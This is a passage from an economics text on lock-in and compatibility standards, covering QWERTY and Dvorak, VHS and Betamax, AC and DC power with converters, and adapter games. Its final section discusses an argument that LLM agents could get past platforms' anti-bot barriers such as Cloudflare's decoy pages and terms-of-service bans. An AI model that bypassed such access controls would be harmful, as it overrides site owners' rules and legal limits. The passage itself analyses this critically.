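| 2.6% | 3,850 hours | nearly 4 years |
| 5% | 2,000 hours | 2 years |
| 20% | 500 hours | 6 months |
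| 40% | 250 hours | 3 months |

These times are too optimistic, because most typists in the trials needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed. Still, a lasting gain of 5% could make retraining worthwhile for a young full-time typist. A 1999 article in *The Economist*, available from the Independent Institute, therefore went too far in concluding that retraining is not worth the cost, however modest. Strong's objection is better, that the same hours of QWERTY practice would have produced a larger gain.

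Beginners have no QWERTY skill to lose, so even a 4% advantage is worth having, provided that the Dvorak layout is no harder to learn and that employers have the machines. Dvorak claimed that his layout was easier to learn, but his studies compared children at a university's laboratory school with students at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. The evidence is therefore weakest on ease of learning, which matters most for replacing a standard one generation at a time.

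### Was QWERTY a poor design?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They relied on the typing trials and on the history of competition between keyboards. In the popular version of that history, QWERTY won because of a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a QWERTY Remington and easily beat a rival who used a different layout and had to look for the keys.

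Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests. At one in New York, a week after his famous victory, McGurrin typed 95.8 words per minute and the next two contestants typed 95.2 and 93.8. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, and a blindfolded colleague typed 129 on one. Speeds from different events are not comparable because the tests differed. But the blindfolded typist is a problem for both David's account and the popular one, since other layouts evidently had touch typists too.

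The rival manufacturers also had ways to promote a better keyboard. In the 1880s and 1890s, most of their customers were offices that did not yet employ typists, and many typists were learning from scratch. Typewriter companies still ran placement services for typists in 1923. A company with a clearly faster layout could have trained typists on it and placed them in offices along with its machines. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the rivals failed because their layouts had no real advantage. This is plausible, but the typing contests measured the speed of only a few champions, and the winners may have had more talent or better machines.

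Another defence of QWERTY is that it solved the problem Sholes designed it to solve. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay examined the ring of typebars inside an 1896 Remington. Neighbouring typebars jammed easily, but separating two letters by one typebar was enough to prevent this. Numbers and punctuation marks could separate some letters, but the rest had to sit next to one another. Kay argues that for these Sholes chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English, such as H and N.

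Kay tested this by counting how often the letters on neighbouring typebars occur together in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. For comparison, he calculated which letters would have been neighbours if the same machine had used an alphabetical or Dvorak keyboard.

| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | once in 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | once in 27 words |
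| Alphabetical | 9,649 | once in 14 words |

The versions for other languages follow the same principle. On an English machine, Z sits between A and S, which would have caused serious trouble with Italian words such as *piazza* and *grazie*. The Italian keyboard puts W in that position. In Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, Z appears directly before or after A or S 3,375 times, while W does so only three times.

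Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit rather than by accident. His evidence is strong for the early Remingtons, but the test assumes that the wiring between keys and typebars stayed the same. A designer who could change the wiring might have prevented jams with another layout too. Kay's evidence also does not explain why QWERTY survived. David pointed out that by the 1890s some machines had no typebars and no longer needed a layout that prevented jams.

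Spain may be a small example of a layout spreading despite a poor fit with the language. A Spanish novel typed on a QWERTY machine produces 1,330 of Kay's risky pairs, compared with only one on an Italian machine, yet the Spanish-speaking world adopted QWERTY. Kay suggests that manufacturers thought the market was too small for its own version, and that American exports then established QWERTY there.

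### David's reply

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argued that critics had misunderstood what QWERTY was meant to illustrate. He did not try to defend the Navy's experiment. Path dependence does not require an inefficient outcome, so proving that QWERTY is a good keyboard would not refute path dependence. This is correct, but it defends a weaker claim than his 1985 claim that the market had chosen the wrong system.

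David also argued that in markets with network effects or skills that are hard to acquire, anyone who believes that the best standard won should have to demonstrate it. Economists usually presume that competition leads to efficient outcomes, but their theory does not guarantee this in such markets. The lack of a guarantee is not evidence of inefficiency, though, so anyone who claims that Dvorak would have been better for society needs evidence too.

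David's objection to critics' use of market behaviour is more persuasive. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied that this reasoning is circular, because the absence of a correction proves there was no failure only if one already assumes that markets correct their failures. His earlier point about employers also applies. An insurance company would pay for the retraining, but its typists could take the benefit elsewhere, so the company might refuse even if the total gain exceeded the cost.

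Finally, David argues that a comparison of keyboards on today's computers leaves out the losses from decades of typing on manual machines, where the differences between layouts may have been larger. Even a small percentage difference in speed can add up to a large loss. A researcher cited by Norman and Fisher mentioned 20 million typists and machines in 1975. If there had been 20 million full-time typists, a 5% gain in speed would have saved the work of nearly a million of them.

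Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, limits that period to the years between Dvorak's invention and the arrival of the personal computer. He adds that QWERTY was technically but not necessarily economically inefficient in those years, since a better keyboard may not be worth the cost of changing. David's way of counting is right for judging the original choice, but only future costs and benefits matter to someone deciding whether to switch.

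### Five conditions for harmful lock-in

The arguments over QWERTY suggest five conditions that have to hold at the same time for lock-in to be harmful:

1. Network effects are strong, so that a user who leaves alone loses much of the standard's value.
2. A better alternative exists, and users can recognise that it is better.
3. The total gains from moving exceed the total switching costs.
4. Users cannot coordinate a move, and no sponsor is able to organise one.
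5. No adequate converter exists that would let people move one at a time.

If the first condition fails, users can leave individually. If the second or third fails, they have no good reason to move, or can't know that they have one. If the fourth or fifth fails, the lock-in may delay a better standard but is unlikely to last.

QWERTY met the first condition when typists worked in typing pools and needed an employer whose machines had the layout they knew. It hardly meets that condition now, because people mostly type on their own devices and an email's recipient can't tell which layout the sender used. The main remaining network effect is the inconvenience of using someone else's keyboard.

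The second condition holds only weakly. Dvorak is probably faster, but only by about 5%, and even a well-informed office manager in 1960 would have had trouble recognising this. The Navy's trial, reportedly run by Dvorak's inventor, favoured Dvorak, while Strong's favoured QWERTY. The case is weaker still for the 1890s, because no trial established that the Ideal keyboard was faster.

The third condition applies differently to trained typists and beginners. Strong's results and the payback times make a net gain doubtful for most people who already type well. For beginners the gain could have been small but real, and over several decades it might have justified training new typists on Dvorak while existing typists kept QWERTY. Offices would then have needed both kinds of machine for many years, and nobody has measured the cost of that.

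The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. Dvorak owned the patent and promoted the layout for forty years, and the Navy was large enough to retrain and re-equip its own typists. Both were possible organisers of a switch, so their failure may mean that the gain was too small to interest anyone. But an inventor with a patent has less power to change a standard than a typewriter company, and ordinary employers had little reason to pay for a skill that their typists could take elsewhere. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, the American National Standards Institute recognised Dvorak as an alternative standard in 1982, but this official approval did not end QWERTY's dominance.

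The fifth condition does not hold for the machines. In the 1930s it cost only $5 to resolder a typewriter for a different layout. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, and today's major operating systems offer both layouts as a setting. Typists still have to retrain, which accounts for most of the switching cost, but these options let a person learn Dvorak without waiting for anyone else. Few have done so, even though people who type for themselves, unlike McCloskey's insurance company, would keep the whole benefit.

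QWERTY is therefore a real case of lock-in, at least for the typewriter era, but a poor example of harmful lock-in. The people it most plausibly harmed learned to type between 1936 and the arrival of personal computers, and even they probably lost a few per cent of typing speed.

### The trouble with famous cases

Economists chose QWERTY as an example because it seemed to be a clear case of a market stuck with an inferior standard, and it became famous for that reason. Liebowitz and Margolis counted 28 citations of David's 1985 article in 1994 alone, four years after they had published their objections to it. Most of those citations were uncritical.

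Choosing cases in this way can make lock-in seem far more common than it is. Suppose 100 old standards each face a better rival and five survive. If historians write about all five survivors but only five of the 95 that gave way, half of the well-known cases will show lock-in, although the true rate is one in twenty.

The bias can also run the other way, because a standard may be so entrenched that nobody develops a rival, leaving no failed competitor for historians to find. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to successful replacements, such as computers replacing typewriters and Windows replacing DOS, but they too chose examples that supported their argument. Discrediting the QWERTY example removes one piece of evidence for harmful lock-in but doesn't show that it is rare.

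David accepted part of this criticism. He wrote in 1999 that keyboards and railway gauges are useful illustrations because they were settled long ago and are still in use, and that most technologies are disrupted more often. To estimate how often markets get stuck, researchers would have to list every standard that faced a serious rival in an industry before looking at which ones survived, then check each one against the five conditions. A single case can still show which conditions matter, especially if an established standard lost.

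## VHS, Betamax and the advantage of an installed base

Betamax had the early lead in home video recorders but lost to VHS. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975, about eighteen months before the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched VHS. A cassette made for one would not play on the other. Betamax still made up 56% of the two formats' production in 1977, according to Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom's *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992). VHS overtook it the next year, and by the end of the 1980s Sony and its partners had stopped making Betamax machines.

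An early lead normally helps a standard because later buyers want to join the larger group. How much it helps depends on what those buyers gain from existing users and which standard they expect others to choose.

### When users agree on the better standard

Buyers in Arthur's model consider only past adoptions. In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked what happens if users also consider how others will respond to their choice. As Farrell and Klemperer explain, if fully informed users choose one after another and network effects are strong, they never end up on a standard that all of them consider worse.

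Suppose three firms use standard A when a better standard, B, appears. Each firm in turn decides once whether to move, and its payoff depends on how many firms end up on the same standard:

| Firms on the standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays each firm | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B pays each firm | 1 | 5 | 9 |

If only one firm has moved to B when firm 3 chooses, firm 3 gets 5 by moving and 4 by staying, so it moves. If both of the others have moved, it gets 9 by moving and 2 by staying, so it moves then too. Once firm 1 has moved, firm 2 therefore knows that firm 3 will move, and that it will get 9 itself by moving to B and 2 by staying alone on A. Firm 1 can therefore count on 9 if it moves, and it can get at most 6 if it stays. All three firms move, even though the first would earn only 1 if nobody followed.

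This reasoning is convincing for three firms but much less so for a thousand, because the first firm would have to trust a long chain of inferences by the others. A large user can shorten the chain. If one company owned firms 1 and 2 and moved both, firm 3 would only have to compare 9 with 2. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that markets with at least one very large participant are less likely to get stuck in this way.

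When users disagree, those who choose early have more influence. Farrell and Klemperer call this the New Hampshire Theorem, after the state whose early primary gives its voters extra weight in choosing American presidential candidates.

### How doubt about others causes excess inertia

Firms often don't know what other firms want. Suppose firm 1 believes the other two will both follow it with probability q and will otherwise both stay. Moving then yields 9q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 8q on average, while staying yields 6. Firm 1 moves only if q is greater than 5/8, or 62.5%.

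If each firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the others will follow it to B, none is confident enough to go first, even if all three would have followed. This is the excess inertia in Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model.

The firms could ask one another, and that works if they all want the same thing. But a firm that slightly prefers A has a reason to claim it will never move, so the others can't rely on what it tells them. Farrell and Klemperer report that even with two groups, talking may not solve the problem if each group's preferences are private.

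### Excess inertia and its opposite

In many markets, existing users keep the equipment they have, and only new buyers choose between the standards. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that such a market can keep an old standard when switching would be better overall, or switch when keeping the old one would be better.

A switch to a better standard can fail to start because the first buyers bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Suppose buyers keep a machine for two years, and one using the old standard, A, is worth 10 a year to them. The first buyers of the new standard, B, would get only 3 in the first year, when few others have it, and 16 in the second, when the next year's buyers have joined them. That total of 19 is less than the 20 they would get from A, so they choose A. The next year's buyers face the same choice and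 also choose A. If the first group had chosen B, each later buyer would have got 32 over two years, but the later buyers were not there to pay the first group to go ahead. Farrell and Saloner compared users in this position to penguins that want to fish but fear that the first one into the water will meet a predator.

The opposite error, excess momentum, is a rush to a new standard that leaves users as a whole worse off. Suppose 100 people already own A and cannot change, and 100 new buyers will all choose the same standard. A is worth 10 to each person if all 200 use it but only 6 if 100 do. B is worth 11 to each of the 100 new buyers. They choose B and gain 1 each, or 100 in total, while the owners of A lose 4 each, or 400. The new buyers will choose B if it is worth more than 10 to each of them, but the move benefits users as a whole only if B is worth more than 14 to each new buyer.

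Expectations can strengthen either effect. If buyers expect future sales to follow past ones, they compare a new standard that has few users with an old one that nearly everybody uses, which makes an early lead even more powerful than in Arthur's model. If they expect the new standard to take over, it often will, even if it is worse. Announcing the new standard before it is on sale can therefore help it, because buyers who wait for it do not add to the old one's installed base. Conversely, a temporary price cut by the established firm can keep a rival out permanently.

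An established platform's advantage also depends on how quickly users switch. *Migration Between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2017) models users of an established platform who get chances to switch at random times. The platform's advantage is greater if its average share stays higher during the changeover, because anyone who leaves early then spends longer in a small network. Rapid market growth reduces this advantage, because new buyers soon outnumber the old users.

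Theory alone does not establish whether markets more often keep an old technology too long or adopt a new one too readily. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed. But *Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) finds conditions under which markets adopt new incompatible technologies too readily.

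### Sponsors who lose money early to win later

A sponsor can compensate the first buyers for the risk of joining a small network. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models sponsors that accept early losses in the hope of profiting once their standard has won.

Suppose that one group of buyers arrives early and an equally large group arrives later. The later group will pay up to 15 per unit for whichever standard the first group chose. The costs of supplying one unit are:

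| | Early cost | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If neither standard has a sponsor, competition keeps the price of each equal to its cost. Early buyers choose A because it costs them 10 and B costs 12, and later buyers follow them, even though B would cost less overall.

If both standards have sponsors, each sponsor can give up the profit it expects to earn later to attract early buyers. A's sponsor expects to earn 15 − 10 = 5 per unit later, so it can charge as little as 5 at first. B's sponsor expects to earn 15 − 6 = 9, so it can charge as little as 3, and B wins. If only A has a sponsor, A can sell for 5 while B still costs 12, so A wins even though it is the more expensive standard. This agrees with Katz and Shapiro's results. Without sponsors, the standard that is better today has the advantage. With two sponsors, the advantage goes to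 the standard that will be better tomorrow. A lone sponsor may win with an inferior standard.

Competition between two sponsors can also give too much advantage to the technology that will be cheaper later. In the example, the sponsor that loses the early buyers leaves the market. In Katz and Shapiro's model, it stays and limits what the winner can charge later. B's low later cost then raises its sponsor's profit if B wins and lowers the profit of A's sponsor if A wins. If B's early cost rose from 12 to 17, B would still win, even though supplying everyone with B would cost 23 per pair of units, compared with 20 for A.

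Farrell and Klemperer think that, in practice, firms are more likely to offer early buyers too little, because they cannot predict their later profits accurately or always borrow against them. A sponsor can also attract early buyers without selling below cost by licensing its standard to competitors, as JVC did. Licensing gives buyers a reason to expect many suppliers and low prices in future.

### How Sony lost its lead

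Sony's leaders knew the company couldn't establish a world standard by itself. It had agreed with JVC and JVC's much larger parent, Matsushita, on a common format for the U-Matic, a bulky cassette machine sold mainly to schools and other institutions. Sony's engineers felt that the compromises in that agreement had delayed their entry into the home market. When Sony showed Betamax to other companies in late 1974, it had already begun to prepare its factories, so changing the design to suit a partner would have been expensive.

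The companies objected mainly that a Betamax cassette held only one hour. The American electronics company RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and concluded that a successful machine needed at least two hours. RCA abandoned its own design after seeing Sony's, but did not adopt Betamax. Matsushita also doubted that one hour was enough.

In July 1975 Hitachi asked Sony for a Betamax licence. Sony refused, saying the format was not yet ready. Hitachi also needed a partner that would supply finished machines for it to sell under its own name, which JVC was willing to do and Sony was not. Hitachi chose VHS that December, ten months before VHS recorders went on sale, and then helped JVC to recruit Sharp and Mitsubishi. JVC also invited its partners to help improve the format, which gave them a stake in its future. In the summer of 1976 Japan's trade ministry tried to negotiate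 a common standard and suggested that JVC adopt Betamax, but the companies could not agree.

Matsushita publicly adopted VHS in January 1977. The next month RCA asked it for a machine that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem and doubled the recording time to four hours within two months. By the end of March it had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines that year.

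General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands then joined the VHS group because they expected RCA's choice to become the American standard. Betamax still had the larger installed base, so they were acting on a forecast. In August RCA announced lower prices than Sony's, and Sony and its American partner Zenith took more than two months to match them. Zenith was paying $100 more for each Betamax machine than RCA was paying for each VHS machine.

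Matsushita could also produce far more machines than Sony. In 1978 it could make 100,000 recorders a month, and the VHS group as a whole could make 126,000. Sony, Toshiba and Sanyo together could make 65,000 Betamax machines. The figures below, from Cusumano and colleagues, give production in thousands.

| Year | Betamax | VHS | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% |
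| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% |

### Did the better format lose?

In the popular account, Betamax was the better format because it had a better picture. Cusumano and colleagues found picture quality hard to compare, but concluded that VHS was not superior and may have been worse. Some JVC staff objected to the four-hour version of VHS because it sacrificed picture quality. Someone who wanted the best copy of a broadcast therefore had some reason to buy Betamax.

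Liebowitz and Margolis argued that most buyers cared more about playing time, and that VHS won because it offered more of it. Sony had chosen a smaller cassette, which was easier to carry but left less room for tape. The longest recording times on the two formats were:

| Period | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1976 to February 1977 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| March to September 1977 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
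| October 1977 to September 1978 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| October 1978 to February 1979 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| March to July 1979 | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |
| August 1979 to the end of 1981 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

Cusumano and colleagues give playing time less weight. They argue that neither format ever had more than a temporary advantage in features, price or picture quality, and that Sony matched the original VHS's two-hour playing time within five months.

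The timing partly supports Liebowitz and Margolis. VHS gained 16 percentage points of market share in 1978, when it could record for twice as long as Betamax for most of the year. It gained only one point in 1979, when Sony was briefly ahead on recording time. But Matsushita's factories and RCA's sales network also began to have their full effect around 1978, so the causes cannot be separated using market shares alone. The two explanations also overlap, because RCA had turned down Betamax over its playing time, and RCA's later support for VHS brought in other American brands.

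Lewin points out that video formats are harder to rank than keyboards. Typists mainly want speed and accuracy, which researchers can measure. Video buyers care about picture quality, playing time, cassette size and durability, and it is hard to know how they weigh these without observing what they buy. Even their purchases are an imperfect guide when network effects are strong. A person who bought VHS in 1985 because the local shop had more films for it may not have preferred its design.

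In 1978, VHS was probably the better format for someone who wanted to record a long film or a football match while they were out, though a collector who cared most about picture quality might reasonably have preferred Betamax. Lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists. Nobody has shown that users as a whole would have been better off with Betamax, so the case does not meet that condition.

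### Film rental came later

Film rental is another common explanation for VHS's win over Betamax. Film companies and rental shops offered more titles for the format with more owners, and the larger selection attracted more buyers. This is the indirect network effect that Katz and Shapiro described for personal computers.

However, VHS took the lead before most VCR owners cared about rented films. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American owners bought no recorded tapes. They mainly recorded television programmes to watch later, and blank cassettes were easy to find in both formats. In 1983, 40% of owners still never used recorded tapes, and only 8% called them important.

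RCA and JVC had secured an advantage in recorded films before the market grew. In 1978 RCA gave buyers two free films with each recorder, through an agreement with Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on cassette. Magnetic Video later expanded its copying capacity to 2.4 VHS tapes for every Betamax tape. In Britain, many households rented their televisions, and the leading rental companies had agreements with JVC and Hitachi. When these companies expanded into recorders and films, they emphasized VHS. By one estimate, VHS already accounted for 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980.

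Sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Betamax production had risen every year until 1984, even as the format's share fell, but production dropped by 44% in 1985. Zenith had moved to VHS in 1984. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS would probably have won even without film rental, but that rental hastened the end of Betamax and prevented it from surviving as a second format. Farrell and Klemperer report the economist Landis Gabel's suggestion that Sony may have misjudged its prices because it did not foresee how much rental would increase the value of a popular format.

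### Why the installed base did not protect Betamax

Betamax had a larger installed base than VHS at the end of 1977, but both were small compared with the later market. In the first three years, manufacturers made about 619,000 Betamax and 449,000 VHS machines, together less than half of one per cent of the almost 240 million they had made by the end of 1988. VHS production in 1978 alone was five times Betamax's lead of 170,000.

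Those early Betamax machines also gave later buyers little reason to choose the same format. A recorder was useful for taping programmes even if nobody else owned one, and few people exchanged tapes. Sony weakened what advantage the early machines did provide, because its two-hour model of March 1977 was not compatible with the original one-hour machine. By the time film rental had made the network effect strong, VHS had the larger installed base.

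The launch date therefore mattered less than the partners JVC and Matsushita had recruited by 1977, who supplied factories, well-known brands and eventually films. The case is good evidence that the first standard on the market doesn't always win, but much weaker evidence that markets can escape a well-established standard, since Betamax never was one. Nearly all of the 26 million Betamax machines were made after VHS had taken the lead, and their owners were left with a format for which shops eventually stocked few new films. Nobody has measured whether their losses outweighed the benefits of a single standard for everyone else, so the case might include some of Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum.

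According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC earned little on its investment because it had shared the VHS technology so openly. Its share of production was usually below 20%, and Matsushita made more VHS recorders than JVC every year from 1977 to 1984.

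## AC, DC and the use of converters

Direct and alternating current competed to become the standard for electricity supply in the 1880s and 1890s. Direct current lost, but its equipment, unlike Betamax recorders, remained useful for decades. Converters could turn one kind of current into the other, so a power company could adopt alternating current and keep much of its direct-current system. Some researchers now expect AI agents to translate between incompatible digital services in a similar way. If they are right, it will matter much less which standard spreads first.

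### Why neither current won at first

Direct current (DC) flows in one direction, while alternating current (AC) reverses many times a second. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in New York's financial district in 1882 and supplied DC at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, a 1992 article in *Material History Review*, he chose this low voltage because higher voltages made his bulbs unsteady and electric shocks more dangerous.

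The low voltage limited how far the power could travel. The power a wire delivers is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so a wire with a hundredth of the copper wastes no more power. At 110 volts, the copper became too expensive beyond about a mile. Edison's three-wire design extended the range, but only to about six miles.

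AC could travel much further than DC because a transformer, essentially two coils of wire placed close together, could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. DC had no comparably simple device.

*The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes the 1880s as a stalemate between AC and DC. DC was simpler and cheaper, and it prevailed in dense cities, where a station had enough customers nearby. AC was better where customers lived further apart. By 1890 AC's range was growing, but electric streetcars ran on DC, mines were installing DC motors, and the new electrochemical industry required DC.

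The public quarrel was mostly about safety. Edison's laboratory electrocuted dogs, calves and horses to show that high-voltage AC was dangerous. Two engineering projects did more to settle the choice between AC and DC. In 1891 a German and a Swiss company sent AC 111 miles from Lauffen to Frankfurt, and in 1893 the developers of a large power station at Niagara Falls chose AC as well. Yet the first customer for Niagara's power needed DC to make aluminium, and the streetcars of Buffalo, 22 miles away, needed it too.

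### The rotary converter

An AC motor can drive a DC generator. In 1887 the inventor Charles Bradley combined the two in a single machine, the rotary converter. His attorney thought the idea too obvious to patent, but the attorney's law partner applied anyway and succeeded.

With a rotary converter, a company could generate AC in bulk at a distant station, send it to the city at high voltage and convert it to DC close to the customers. The city's existing DC cables, lamps and motors could stay in use. GlobalSpec's *Power Electronics Design* describes how the New York subway generated and distributed AC but ran its trains on DC from rotary converters.

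Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn studied this episode in 1988 and called such devices gateway technologies. The French version of their study, David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, credits the converter with a part in the spread of AC and the displacement of DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, summarises their main finding that the converter was technically neutral, since it could work in either direction, but did not affect the contest neutrally. This is probably because AC's producers gained access to every DC customer, while DC's producers could not send power far enough to compete for AC customers and so gained little from being able to reach them.

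The firms' interests had also changed by then. Edison's companies became part of General Electric in 1892, and the new firm soon made AC equipment. It also owned Bradley's patent, which its rival Westinghouse discovered only after Westinghouse's leading designer had developed improved converters. Because General Electric sold both AC and DC equipment, it had much less reason to use the patent to keep AC out of the cities than a firm that sold only DC equipment would have had.

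DC declined slowly. Electrical journals from Britain, Germany and the United States show that AC had little effect on commercial supply until the late 1890s, and that sales of both AC and DC rose quickly in the early 1900s. Politics caused some of the delay, because large AC systems threatened the small networks that local governments owned. London's municipalities kept their networks, so an AC station at Deptford, planned for a million lamps, lacked the market it needed. By the First World War, the best arrangement was usually to generate and transmit AC but use DC for local distribution and motors. New York's power company supplied DC to a few customers in Manhattan until 2007.

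DC has since returned in places where it was once weakest, now that electronic converters can change its voltage efficiently. GE cites the high-voltage lines that bring power ashore from offshore wind farms as an example of modern grids building on Edison's DC networks. Scientific American's *Edison's Revenge* adds that more devices now use DC and more sources generate it, which has led some people to reconsider AC's place in the grid. Computers use DC, so some data centres distribute it inside the building to avoid repeated conversions. Converters kept both systems usable, so engineers could go back to DC where it became the better choice.

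This is good evidence that a converter can end a standards war cheaply, but weaker evidence that converters help people escape a bad standard, because DC was not a bad standard for a dense city in 1890. The network effect was also fairly local. A household needed lamps that matched its own supply, but lost nothing if the next town used a different current.

### An adapter in the A/B game

In the game with standards A and B, a neutral adapter can favour one side. With 90% of the population on A and 10% on B, a user of A earns 2.8 on average. Someone with an adapter can use both standards, earning 3 from each user of A and 5 from each user of B. This averages 3.2, minus the adapter's cost, c, so the adapter is worth buying if c is below 0.4. If everyone is on A, the adapter gains nothing and its buyer loses c.

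An adapter adds 4 to the payoff from each meeting with a user of B, so the first buyers benefit only if B's share is greater than c/4, where c is the adapter's cost. If the adapter costs 0.3, that share is 7.5%. Without an adapter, no user of A would switch to B until B had more than a third of the population.

The table shows what happens as adapters spread when c = 0.3, assuming that two people who can each use either standard will choose B.

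| A only | Both | B only | A-only user earns | User of both earns | B-only user earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.66 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.41 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.34 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 4.7 | 5 | 5 |

The first person to buy an adapter gains only 0.1, but each purchase makes the next more valuable because everyone with an adapter can also use B. Once fewer than 15% of people use only A, the adapter costs more than it is worth, and people can drop A altogether. The population reaches the better standard without the initial slump in payoffs that a gradual move caused in the original game.

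The result depends on which standard people with adapters use with each other. If they keep using A out of habit, an adapter is useful only for reaching the original 10% on B. Its value then stays at 0.4 no matter how many people buy one, and most interactions still use A, the worse standard.

Farrell and Simcoe call using both standards "multi-homing", as when a shop accepts several kinds of payment card. They point out that converters also spare the two sides from having to agree. Each side publishes its own specification, and whoever expects to benefit builds the converter. In Berg's example from the 1980s, suppliers sold translator chips that connected North American and British systems for sending text to television screens.

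### When converters do harm

Conversion usually involves some loss. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Farrell and Saloner (1992) found that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that adding converters can make them even less efficient.

Suppose two offices exchange documents and prefer different word processors. Each office values its favourite at 3 more than the other program, and values perfect file exchange at 10. Without a converter, the second office gives up its favourite and joins the first, so the first gets 13 and the second gets 10. Then a converter goes on sale for 0.5, but it spoils some of the formatting, so the exchange is worth only 8 to each office. The second office buys it and goes back to its favourite program, ending the common standard, because 8 + 3 − 0.5 = 10.5 is more than 10. The first office now gets 11 instead of 13,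 and the total falls from 23 to 21.5. In the same way, a converter that is good enough for most purposes can postpone agreement on a common standard, and Berg lists weaker incentives to standardise among its effects.

Another problem is who pays for converters. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) examines converters that serve both networks whichever side buys them, so each group would like the other to pay. Suppose a converter costs $100 and the interest rate is 10%, so waiting a year saves $10. A new network gains 1,000 users a year, and access to each thousand is worth $5 a year to someone on the old network. If the new users buy no converters, a person on the old network buys one after two years, when its benefit to them reaches the $10 a year saved by waiting. But each converter benefits the new users as much as its buyer, so buying after one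 year would have been best for the two groups together. Choi also found that the wrong group may end up paying, because a large installed base can make newcomers buy all the converters even after they have become the majority.

The owner of a standard may also obstruct a converter. In the A/B game, a sponsor of A with 90% of the market would only have to push the adapter's cost above 0.4 to stop people buying it. Farrell and Saloner found that the sole supplier of one technology may have an incentive to do this. For example, Atari developed a converter that let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo stopped the converter by asserting its rights over an encryption chip built into each new game. A firm can also let the converter work badly, which is harder to prove.

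Owners of a standard do not always resist converters. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* models two rival firms that negotiate over converters for digital goods. Unless network effects are very large, the firms agree to offer converters to all customers at a low price, and both are better off. Firms are therefore most likely to block converters where network effects are strongest, which is also where users most need them.

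### Agents as universal adapters

Building a converter used to take a team of engineers for each pair of systems. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents based on language models have changed this so much that they will undermine lock-in across the internet. The argument has three main steps:

1. Digital services stay incompatible partly because connecting them is expensive and partly because large platforms want to keep their users.
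2. Agents remove much of the expense. Given two data formats, an agent can work out which fields correspond and write the code that converts one into the other. Other programs can then reuse that code without calling the model again.
3. Agents also weaken the platforms' control. A platform can refuse to offer an interface for other programs, but it still has to show its pages to people, and an agent can read those pages and press the same buttons.

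Marro and Torr conclude that almost any two services will be able to exchange data, whether or not their owners cooperate. Users could then move their data to a competitor or use several services at once.

In the A/B game, this corresponds to a fall in c. If an adapter costs 0.3, nobody buys it until 7.5% of the population is on B, but if it costs 0.004, the threshold is only 0.1%. If translation were free and perfect, A's installed base would hardly protect it.

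Evidence for the second step includes systems that read the documentation of hundreds of online services and write working requests to them. For the third step, Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. The best success rate rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. Agents have kept improving since then, so it would be unwise to base an objection on their current limits.

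But WebArena tests agents only on websites that do not try to stop them. Many real platforms now forbid automated access in their terms of service, and the security company Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages. These barriers serve the same purpose as Nintendo's chip. Marro and Torr know about such defences but expect agents to get through, because a sufficiently advanced agent can do whatever a person can do on a computer. That may be true technically, but Nintendo won by asserting its legal rights, and a better converter would not have helped Atari. A business is unlikely to depend on a connection that a court might shut down.

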